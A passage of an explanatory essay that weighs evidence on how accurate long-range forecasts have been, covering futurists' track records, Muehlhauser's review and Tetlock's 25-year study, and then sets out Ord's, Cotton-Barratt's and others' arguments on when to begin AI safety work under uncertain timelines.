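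However, averaging makes "true" very hard to reach. If 27 of 34 volunteers rate a statement 1 for "true" and the other seven rate it 5 for "false", the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". One reader recalculated the results without the nine volunteers who had left large gaps. Three statements still came out as true under Luu's method, but "true" was the most common rating for 14 statements, or 13%. The gaps were also fairly small overall, since the 34 volunteers supplied 3,078 of a possible 3,570 ratings. Luu's complaint has more force against the first panel, where only two people rated more than half of the 172 statements.

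The more important dispute is whether modern forecasters reason any better. Luu thinks the extra care Karnofsky credits them with helps only if their probabilities come from real understanding. His example is Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, and uses that to estimate when such AI will arrive. Karnofsky summarised its estimate as about a 50% chance by 2055 and 80% by 2100.

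Luu objects that the result depends heavily on how much cheaper computing will become, and that the report's figure for this was a guess by someone without deep expertise in computer chips. The model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI if computers never improve and an 88% chance if computing power is free and unlimited. He thinks that attaching a precise probability to a guess makes it look more reliable than it is, and that the method is basically the same as the old futurists'.

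A defender of the report, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, replied that Luu was wrong to say sixfold cheaper computing raised the chance from 34% to 52%, because the actual difference was closer to a thousandfold. Luu corrected his post. The defender also argued that the guess about computing costs was not arbitrary, since physics limits how cheap computing can become and past trends suggest a minimum improvement. He thought uncertainty about how much computation the training would need mattered far more.

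The reply removes the strangest result that Luu attributed to the model, but his general warning still applies, because a forecaster can follow all the recommended habits and still put poor guesses into a model.

### Strict grading and the choice of people

Luu's percentages are very low in large part because he graded strictly. Kaku predicted that by 2020 people would speak to their appliances and the appliances would speak back. Luu called this "directionally pretty good" but marked it wrong because Kaku implied that such appliances would be everywhere. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong too, because both parts had to be true. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, were certainly in wide use by then, so Kurzweil got no credit for one of his most important insights.

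Luu also refuses to grade any statement that something "may" happen. Kaku wrote that by 2020 anyone might be able to have their personal DNA code on a CD. Companies were selling whole-genome sequencing for less than $1,000 by then, so a grader interested in foresight would want to give him some credit. One reader was annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while excluding the predictions in which they expressed doubt. On reflection, the reader accepted that "may" is of little use in a track record, and that a forecaster who is unsure should give a probability.

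The strict rule does not fully explain the futurists' low scores. Luu also applied it to Yegge, who still scored 50%, and he says a looser rule would have given Yegge 7 or 8 out of 9. Luu did not regrade the futurists under a looser rule, but the volunteers' ratings suggest that doing so would have raised Kurzweil's score several times over, though it would have stayed below 50%.

The choice of people matters at least as much as the grading. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did much better than his futurists even when near misses count as misses. People often become known as futurists by promoting bold visions to a large audience, so Wikipedia's list may contain an unusual number of people who exaggerate, while Karnofsky's novelists may be better forecasters than most. One team would have to grade both groups by the same rule to find out how much of the gap is due to the people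 and how much to the graders.

### Kurzweil's AI forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecasts about AI look much better now than when Luu graded them. Luu marked as wrong Kurzweil's prediction that computers would be making their own art in every field, including music, by 2019. In 2026, AI systems produce enormous quantities of pictures, songs and prose. Kurzweil also expected people to begin forming deep relationships with automated personalities by 2019, and some people now have them with chatbots.

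His predictions about machines in the physical world have done worse. He expected that by 2019 household robots would be ubiquitous and reliable, and computers would do most of the driving. Neither is true in 2026. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's first results noted that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done better on software, where several of his predictions were coming true a few years late.

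Kurzweil's most important forecast is that AI will reach human level by 2029. His measure of this is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass by 2029, under detailed rules they had negotiated. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had any idea how to do it and that the date was highly unrealistic.

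AI models now converse fluently on almost any subject, write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They are unreliable at some tasks that people find easy, so whether they have reached human level depends on the definition. But a date that many experts dismissed in 2010 now looks reasonable, and some would call it cautious.

Kurzweil was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected researchers to reverse engineer the human brain, but companies built today's models by training neural networks on vast amounts of text. Luu argues that, on a strict reading, a prediction fails if it comes true in a different way from the one the forecaster described. That standard is too strict for someone who only needs to know when to start preparing, but it is more reasonable for someone deciding what to prepare, since research on the safety of copied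 brains would have been of limited help in making chatbots safe.

Kurzweil argues for leniency about dates. If a computer passes the test in 2033, he will lose the bet, but he says he will still have been far closer to the truth than critics who expected it to take centuries. An error of four years would be small for a society deciding whether to begin work decades in advance. The argument is much weaker for his predictions about 2009, which he made only about ten years ahead and mostly about products that companies were already developing.

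## The view that old forecasts cannot settle the question

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about how well past futurists did, but both treat the record as informative. By 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Karnofsky's organisation, had come to doubt that it is. He wanted to know how far a grantmaker should rely on forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, so he searched for studies that had scored large collections of them. He found it difficult to learn much of value from the results, and concluded that the evidence is too poor to show whether long-range forecasting works.

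### Seven obstacles

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and was slightly too high. Muehlhauser contrasts such forecasts with a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that plays chess better than people but can do nothing else would count as one of these machines. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 2000, so the forecast's score depends on the answer.

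Forecasters can work around vague wording by naming judges in advance. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people estimated the chance that two companies would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people were to judge the evidence, with three physicists to settle any disagreement. Using judges makes it possible to score almost any question, but it is expensive, and forecasters have to predict what the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop.

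Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources with substantially different figures, one of which covered only people aged 15 and older.

Missing probabilities and baselines also make old forecasts hard to judge. Forecasters who expressed any doubt usually wrote "possibly" or "likely", words that different people use for very different probabilities. A fair baseline would be a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a simple extension of the trend at that time. Researchers can sometimes still extend the old trend, but it is too late to take the poll.

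Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. The organisers rarely had several people or methods compete on the same questions.

The sixth obstacle is that even a clear difference in accuracy is hard to explain. Very few studies were designed to separate the effect of a forecasting method from the effects of the subject and the forecaster's ability.

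Finally, past forecasters may differ too much from present ones for their record to show how well present ones will do. Muehlhauser's colleagues wrote their forecasts quickly while filling in a form about a proposed grant, and many of their questions were vague. But they had read the research on forecasting, and many had trained in calibration. It is unclear whether they should expect to do better or worse than the people in the old studies. Future forecasters can fix most of the other problems by keeping better records, but even perfect records would not fix this one.

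### Five studies of old forecasts

Several researchers have nevertheless scored large sets of old forecasts. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in *The Year 2000*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered a wider range of sources. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a member of that team to write *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which studied forecasts in six fields, all with horizons of at least ten years.

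*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. It also describes a 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, who checked a Delphi panel's forecasts about mental health care. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

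| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technical innovations, from 1967 | 33 | eight panellists' average rating was "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios in mental health care, from 1981 | 30 | the scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 on technology | 1 or more | the event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
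| Mullins | 435 in six fields | 10 or more | the same timing rule | 152 of 435 (35%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, from the 1990s | 20–30 | the technology existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% on average |

The Delphi result is the easiest to compare with chance, because the panel predicted that nine scenarios would happen and nine would not. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty. The panel probably knew something, but 18 forecasts in a single field are limited evidence.

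Muehlhauser (2017) examined *The Year 2000* two years before his general review. Albright's panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The panellists differed greatly on how many of the hundred forecasts had come true.

Muehlhauser could not say whether 45% was a good result, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations. He was more certain that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They called the hundred innovations "very likely" and said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, which suggests that they gave the main hundred more than 83%. If they gave each one 90% and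 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

### Why 76% and 37% cannot be compared

Karnofsky could not interpret two accuracy figures, 76% and 37%. The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti, and the 37% matches Mullins's result for technology alone, where 47 of 128 forecasts succeeded.

The same forecast can count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a robot scout for 2020, and an army first used one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because robot scouts existed by 2020. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so this 25-year forecast would need the robot to arrive between about 2012 and 2028. Mullins would count it as a failure because the robot came too early.

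Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways too. They counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed in any technologically developed country, even if no army had adopted it. The ten assessors, all senior scientists employed by the US Army, could call a forecast half true. The researchers had also dropped statements that were too vague and removed the forecasters' caveats. They chose availability over adoption because, they argue, armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment. This is reasonable for someone planning research, but availability is a weaker indication of whether a technology will matter.

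Their list also includes some nearly opposite predictions. One author predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that laser weapons would not be available on air or ground vehicles. Whatever happened, one of them was likely to be roughly right. Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they did not count the important technologies that nobody predicted.

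Mullins's figure is uncertain for a different reason. The 16 source documents contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, but the researchers could establish the outcomes of only 435. The true success rate would be 20% if all the others failed and 63% if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is wide enough to support Muehlhauser's pessimism.

As a baseline, Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The estimate combines a date picked at random from the next 36 years with an event that could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. Muehlhauser did not find it convincing. Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat a random guess, but the statistical test could not show this. Its starting assumption was that each method was at least as good as guessing, and a method failed only if there was strong evidence against that. Forecasts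 by expert panels passed even though only 17% of those in the test succeeded.

At least 236 of the predicted events had happened by the time of the study, but the timing rule counts only the 152 that happened within the allowed period. The forecasters were therefore considerably better at predicting what would eventually happen than when it would happen.

### Which fields and methods did better

In three of the studies, forecasts about computing did unusually well. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts an average score of 87% for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. The studies used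 different scoring rules, so the scoring method is unlikely to explain all three results.

Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and that anyone could see this in 1967. The economist John Kay argued in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who in 1966 had projected forward the pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little.

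The better record of computing forecasts is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, which depends on cheap computing. However, the computing forecasts may have been easier to make. Expecting businesses to make heavy use of computers took little imagination in 1967, when large companies already had them. A forecaster who foresees cheaper computers may still not know what software will be able to do.

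Across Mullins's six fields, forecasts about population succeeded most often, at 41%, and forecasts about the economy least often, at 19% (17 of 91). Among the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts, extending numerical trends had the highest success rate, at 48%, compared with 30% for building scenarios and 16% for asking experts.

The ranking of methods is weak evidence because each method's results come from only a few documents. All the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Three documents extended numerical trends, and their success rates were 68%, 42% and 20%, a wider spread than that between the average success rates of the main methods. RAND's study was also a Delphi exercise, like the one on mental health care that scored 72% under a different rule. Its wording could also be hard to interpret. It predicted that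 soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942, and the researchers assessing the forecast suspected that they were misreading it.

Fye and colleagues thought that numerical methods were best at predicting when something would happen and experts best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Mullins's data do not support the claim about experts. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the statistical analysis had come true by any date, compared with 52 of the 78 that extended numerical trends.

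The studies also differ on whether accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. In Fye and colleagues' study, it fell from 38% to 14% beyond ten years, but in Mullins's it stayed between 33% and 36% for forecasts from ten to more than twenty years ahead. The timing rule may hide a decline, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a steep fall. The difference may be due to subject matter, since their forecasts were all about technology, while many of Mullins's were about things that change more slowly, such as population.

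### Tetlock's 25-year forecasts

Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding the seven obstacles. Tetlock asked precise questions, collected probabilities and planned from the start to score them. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the results, is known for showing that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. People also cite it as proof that political forecasts are worthless beyond five years. Tetlock himself later wrote that accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due when the book appeared.

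Tetlock and colleagues scored the longer forecasts after the last of them came due in 2022. Forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and that particular borders would change or regions break away. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" column shows the score for giving every event a 0% chance. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every event a chance equal to the rate at which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

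| Question | Specialists | Other forecasters | No change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

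The forecasters' errors were about two and a half times as large at 25 years as at five. But the baselines also got worse, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error after 25 years was still half that of the base rate. They had given an average chance of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. On borders, the forecasters' lead over the base rate shrank from about a third to about an eighth, and specialist knowledge did not help.

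*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) adds that the nuclear specialists did better whatever threshold a decision maker sets for acting on a warning. A government that acts on a 10% risk and one that waits for a 60% risk should therefore both have preferred the specialists.

These results are good evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but they come from a very small study. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, including 15 nuclear specialists across both years, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success rests on three events. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose matters that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, whereas transformative AI would be a much more abrupt change.

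The forecasts of nuclear war better illustrate the problem of judging predictions about rare and enormous events. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the less expert group put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. A single outcome cannot show whose probability was more sensible, and the same will be true of any forecast of an AI catastrophe.

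In a later tournament run by Tetlock's team, most questions were about events one to six months away. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on such short-range questions, predicted events about a year away much better than chance, and roughly as well as events four months away. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but extrapolating from one year to twenty would be a large leap.

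### Acting on weak evidence

The natural reply to Muehlhauser is that weak evidence is still evidence. Tetlock and colleagues make a version of this argument on behalf of those who think long-range forecasting can work. On this view, giving no weight to forecasters with good records would require certainty that some abrupt change had made their skill useless. Skeptics answer that research on long-range forecasting may falsely reassure people that the unknowable is knowable. Karnofsky evidently thought grading old predictions was worthwhile, since he commissioned the Arb study three years after his colleague Muehlhauser's review.

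The reply is right to reject the broadest form of scepticism, that nobody can foresee anything decades ahead. If that were true, the nuclear specialists' results and the repeated success of computing forecasts would be very surprising. But the evidence is too weak for 76%, 37% or any average of the two to show how far to trust a forecast that gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by some date.

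If Muehlhauser is right, critics of early discussion cannot use the failures of past futurists to prove that work on a distant technology is wasted, nor can supporters use the successes to prove that today's forecasts are reliable. Both sides have to argue from what is known about AI and from the consequences of being wrong in each direction.

Muehlhauser did not recommend giving up on forecasts, and his organisation planned to keep making long-range forecasts with stated probabilities so that it could eventually measure its own accuracy. Others have since done this on a larger scale, including in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Writing down a probability, a date and a way of judging the outcome takes little effort, and asking other people the same question at the time provides the baseline that Kahn and Wiener's critics lacked. The drawback is that a forecast made in 2019 about 2040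 cannot be checked until 2040, and the most important decisions about AI may come well before then.

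## The case for starting before anyone knows the date

If no one can reliably forecast when transformative AI will arrive, people who want to prepare for it have to decide when to start without knowing the date. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work lose value when done early and which gain value, using AI as his main example. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

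### Nearsightedness and the reasons not to wait

Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. AI may not be the greatest risk, or self-improvement may not be the most dangerous thing about it. Mainstream researchers may do the same work anyway, or regulation may matter more than technical research. In any of these cases, the researcher has wasted part of the decade. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the closer in time it is to the danger.

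But some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. One is course setting, which means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it. Training the wrong specialists for twenty years wastes far more effort than doing so for two. Another is self-improvement, which means lasting gains in skill, efficiency or influence. A degree taken at the start of a career is useful for longer than one taken near the end.

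Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or by recruiting people who recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Finally, some work has serial depth, which means its stages have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew of needed only a couple of years' head start.

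Money, political influence and trained people can go to whichever problem turns out to matter, so they keep most of their value even when the future is hard to foresee. Ord concluded that general groundwork should come early and research on specific risks should mostly come later. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he found it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He had no data behind either figure, and his conclusion depends heavily on both.

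Ord allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing and hold a movement together. One of his readers went further in 2014, arguing that doing interesting research attracts researchers, while only talking about it attracts people who like to talk. If that is right, a good early paper also attracts researchers, and Ord's two kinds of work are harder to separate than his advice implies.

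### Why an unlikely early date can matter more

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that not knowing when AI will arrive is another reason to start early. If it arrives in fifty years, many people will have had the chance to work on making it safe, but if it arrives in ten, only those who start soon can help.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI first arrives within 20 years, and L is the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years ahead. The value of one extra unit of work on either problem, X, is

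v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p(X) is the probability that people will face problem X and m(X) is the chance that the extra unit of work solves it.

Estimating m(X) requires some idea of how success depends on effort. An earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, supplies one. It assumes that a problem gives way once total effort reaches some threshold, but that nobody knows even roughly where between x and y the threshold lies. If every doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of success with total effort z is

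log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of effort then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether effort rises from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. The gain from one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total so far, so it is about 1.4 points when the total is 10 and 0.14 points when the total is 100.

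Cotton-Barratt then allowed for nearsightedness. Let n(X) be the relevance of a unit of work done today, compared with work done when AI is nearly here, and let r(X) be the total relevant effort that problem X will receive before people need a solution. Then m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X), and dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

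The constants cancel if people are about equally unsure how hard the two problems are. The last ratio has L in the numerator because the more effort a problem will receive, the less an extra unit of effort adds.

Researchers at the institute supplied estimates for each ratio. The last row is for a second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | probability of each arrival period | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
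| n(S)/n(L) | relevance of today's work | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | total effort each problem will receive | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | effort each problem has received so far | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work for AI that comes soon was about three times as valuable as one for AI that comes later, even though the later period was four to five times as likely by the median estimate.

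This first model assumes that work today does not affect how much work others do later. The second assumes the opposite: effort attracts more effort, so the total on each problem grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the total so far then keeps it 1% higher for good. Because success rises with the logarithm of the total, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. One extra unit is a bigger percentage of a small total than of a large one, so if h(X) is the effort to date,

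v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work on the later problem is now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt considered both models extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. Like Ord, he concluded that work on later AI is useful mainly because it attracts further work. Specific research is also worth doing because AI might arrive early.

### How easily the answer changes

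Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which means work on later AI is about eight times as valuable as work on early AI. The highest estimates give 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, or 153 times as much value for work on early AI, though perhaps no single researcher held either combination. The second model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of work deserved attention and that the field might be neglecting early AI.

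Uncertainty about future effort can also lower the result, even if the average estimate stays the same. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 2 or 18 times as much effort as the early one. The average is 10, but the result depends on the average value of an extra unit of effort, which is the average of 1/2 and 1/18, or 1/3.6. Replacing 10 with 3.6 reduces the first model's result from 3.3 to 1.2.

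The logarithm matters just as much. If the value of an extra unit were inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, rather than to total effort itself, the factor of 10 would become about 3.2. The answer would then be about 1, making the two kinds of work about equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions. The earlier essay also gives cases in which the logarithmic rule fails, such as a problem whose difficulty is limited because it has a slow but certain solution.

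A more basic limitation is that the formula compares only two kinds of work done today. It doesn't compare work today with work later, or with other uses of the money. If today's research were almost useless for both problems, n(S) and n(L) would both be close to zero, but their ratio could still be 1.5. The case for starting early therefore needs separate evidence that early work can be relevant.

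### Whether early work stays relevant

The AI safety field of 2014 is a discouraging example. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the field spent $1.75 million that year, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The latter did most of the technical work, and its agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's leading AI systems. Much of the early technical work was therefore aimed at a different kind of system, which is consistent with Ord's point about nearsightedness. The economist Robin Hanson objects to early work on similar grounds.

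The researchers proved more adaptable than the agenda. By 2016 several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they could work on the systems companies were actually building. This modestly supports Ord's view that skills and careers keep their value better than specific results.

Some preparation does not require knowing how the machines will work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that early decisions about protocols and laws still shape the internet, and that people have given very little thought to comparable rules for AI agents, such as who is liable when one causes harm. It also recommends that countries agree on how to govern space resources well before any country can seize them. Such agreements may be easier to reach before anyone knows who would gain from not having them. They can still be badly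 designed, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma.

Long preparation may also produce ideas that nobody has at first. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were giving up bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people who dismiss verifying an AI treaty as impossible have often spent less than a day on the question. But he also says governments first had to accept destroying aircraft they had already paid for. The delay was partly political, so the example is better evidence for starting negotiations early than for starting research early.

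*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a different reason to start research early. Even very incomplete safety research could be useful if AI systems capable of research can take it up later. Without it, people would have to rely more on those systems' judgement about what to study. Slow research would therefore be less likely to go to waste if advanced AI arrived before it was finished. But this would not help research that began from mistaken assumptions, and it requires AI systems that people can trust to continue the work.

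### Whether later workers will be more numerous

Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI also depends on the problem receiving much more effort if it comes later. The AI safety field has grown quickly so far. AI Impacts estimates that spending almost doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, to about $6.6 million. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical work.

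The same analysis puts the growth of the technical workforce at 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the analysis assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the early figures. Its estimate for 2015 is about 50 people, while someone who was around at the time remembered 30 at most. Going from 30 to 600 in ten years would be growth of about 35% a year, if both counts cover the same kind of work.

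The median estimate of a tenfold difference in effort now looks low. The middles of Cotton-Barratt's two periods are 35 years apart, and effort that grows by only 7% a year becomes ten times as large in that time. AI could increase later effort much further. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that if human-level AI stays under control for a long time, funders could hire as many AI researchers as they can afford. The more help a later generation could have, the stronger the case for focusing today's research on scenarios in which that help never comes.

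Resources can also disappear before anyone uses them. Cook and Corlouer calculated how quickly funders should spend their AI safety money in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They recommended spending at least 5% of the total each year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of 3% at most. The highest rate assumed that AI would probably arrive by about 2030 and be hard to make safe. One of the two funders they named was the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after they published.

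Their model replaces Cotton-Barratt's logarithm with an S-shaped curve, on which effort achieves little until there is enough of it to reach the steep part. So a funder with little money may do better to save until it has enough to make a difference. In 2014 the whole field had less than $2 million, so on this view there was a respectable argument for building it up first.

### Planning for a wide spread of dates

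Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should have a similarly broad range, because well-informed experts disagree and many are individually very unsure.

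Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting advanced AI very soon, partly because he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He considers 2028 the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. A government that heard only "2030" would plan for a narrower range of dates than he considers plausible.

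Ord concludes from this that politicians should not pick whichever credible date is most convenient, just as a mayor told of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year should not carry on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until transformative AI has nearly arrived, when only crude responses will be left. Like Cotton-Barratt, but without the algebra, he argues for hedging against an early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then.

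Ord thinks governments and universities do too little of this hedging, while people who already specialise in AI risk may do so much that they neglect slower projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He almost didn't write *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, because he feared transformative AI would arrive first. Founding an organisation, training students or rising through a government department carries a similar risk.

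In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value in this way, but says that would not matter if the project could do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. He thinks the community as a whole should be prepared for both early and late dates, without each person having to cover both. People who can achieve something now should continue, while those with a rare opportunity to build an institution should take it.

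The discount for arriving late is easy to calculate, but the multiple of 10 or 100 is much harder to establish. Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found about ten years ago. Both succeeded, but a fair estimate would also have to include the organisations and fields that never took off, just as a fair assessment of futurists has to include those who were wrong.

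A worked example in *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) is less favourable to slow projects. Someone is considering spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects 15% of the important decisions about AI to come before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. On these figures, the student would lose 15 points of influence while studying and gain 0.4 × 45 = 18 afterwards, so the degree is barely worth taking.

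The calculation changes if one person's work counts for more in the early years, when fewer people are helping and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. tlevin triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third. After rescaling, the degree loses 44 points and gains only 17. tlevin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, because they come from a survey about a slightly different question. But multiplying the early years' weight by a little more than 1.2 would be enough to reverse the decision. A project with ten times the usual benefit would still be worthwhile after the full adjustment, so this counts against ordinary delays more than against Ord's rare opportunities.

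Ord's book example and Cotton-Barratt's formula both leave out how good the future would be if people averted a takeover by AI. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated that this future would be worth 29% and 54% more if AI automated its own research by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, chiefly because a sudden early change would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Correcting for this would reduce Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6.

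The researchers concluded that people who can start direct work on preventing AI takeover immediately should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects need time to absorb large sums. Work on improving the future in other ways pays off most if AI arrives even later. The researchers admit that they could have favoured a different date if they had made their estimates on another day. The distinction between labour and money is more persuasive than the percentage estimates because it rests on how long it takes to hire and train people.

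### Was the 2014 advice right?

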